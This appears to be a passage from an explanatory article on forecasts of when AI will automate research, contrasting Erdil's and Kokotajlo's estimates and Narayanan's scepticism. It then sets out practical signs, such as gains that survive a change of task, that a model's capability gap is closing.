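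His reply is most convincing for the early stage of training, where prediction error has been a useful guide for years, and less convincing for judgement. A model that learns games quickly may still be poor at judging which clinical trial is worth running. Even with a clear measure, the agents in Epoch's InnovationEval didn't invent a good training method, although newer models may do better.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical that AI will rapidly take over research, doubts an earlier step in the reasoning. He notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release products only moderately faster and still need people. He expects humans to keep doing the work that falls between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. His argument doesn't rely on the current weaknesses of research agents, because he accepts that models might soon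 overcome them.

### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep making AI research more productive with roughly the same computing power and real-world data. For this to happen, each improvement has to lead to further improvements over many orders of magnitude before the returns fade. Erdil thinks the evidence can't support high confidence in that, and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

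Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once AI has automated its own research. Gaps caused by slow feedback are a good test of this. A system that learned from very few examples might need one clinical trial where today's methods would need thousands, but it would still have to wait for the results from that trial's patients.

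The dates 2027 and 2040 exaggerate the disagreement because they refer to different achievements. A company could automate AI research long before machines do every job. Erdil also expects fast progress in the near term, including AI that by the end of 2027 can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Many of a laboratory's decisions would be the same under Erdil's forecast and Kokotajlo's. Suppose a project runs until the end of 2028 and depends on a skill that models will acquire only if they overtake human experts generally. A workaround takes 6 weeks to build, and the project would lose 30 weeks without it if the gap remains. The workaround is worthwhile if the gap has more than a 20% chance of lasting. That chance is about 80% on Erdil's figures and a little under 50% on Kokotajlo's, so the laboratory should build it in either case.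 If the workaround took 18 weeks, the threshold would be 60%, and it would be worthwhile only on Erdil's figures.

### Signs that a gap is closing

A group can update these estimates with every new model. The useful signs differ from a simple rise in the best published score:

- **The gain survives a change of task.** A model that has improved at the skill should also do better on a new version, as Epoch checked with the sequel to Slay the Spire. For a laboratory, this means fresh samples, another instrument or last month's unpublished data.
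- **The gain survives the loss of a shortcut.** If removing one trick, such as Earthborne Rangers' overpowered card, brings the old weakness back, the gap is still there.
- **The model needs less help.** Comparing its work with and without expert instructions separates using advice from finding a good approach unaided. When the second score catches up with the first, the group can stop writing the instructions.
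- **An ordinary set-up is enough.** R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports a nearly perfect score with a custom adapter. If only the custom version works, a laboratory has to build and maintain something similar before it can count the gap as closed.
- **Practice helps.** Ten similar jobs with notes should end better than two. If the tenth is no better than the second, the model may be more capable than its predecessor and still be unable to learn the laboratory's methods.

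Developers' behaviour can give an earlier sign that a gap may close. When several companies start to report scores on the same benchmark, or sell a product that depends on the skill, they have a reason to train for it. The score may then rise quickly, and the group should check related tasks that the benchmark leaves out.

Judgement is harder to track because the results arrive late. A research group can ask each new model to make decisions the group already faces, such as which of four experiments to run first, and seal the answers until the results are in. The group should record its own choices at the same time. After 20 decisions, a difference of two or three good choices between the model and the group could easily be luck, so only a large and repeated advantage would justify handing such decisions to the model. If the group starts the record now, it will have this evidence when a better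 model arrives.
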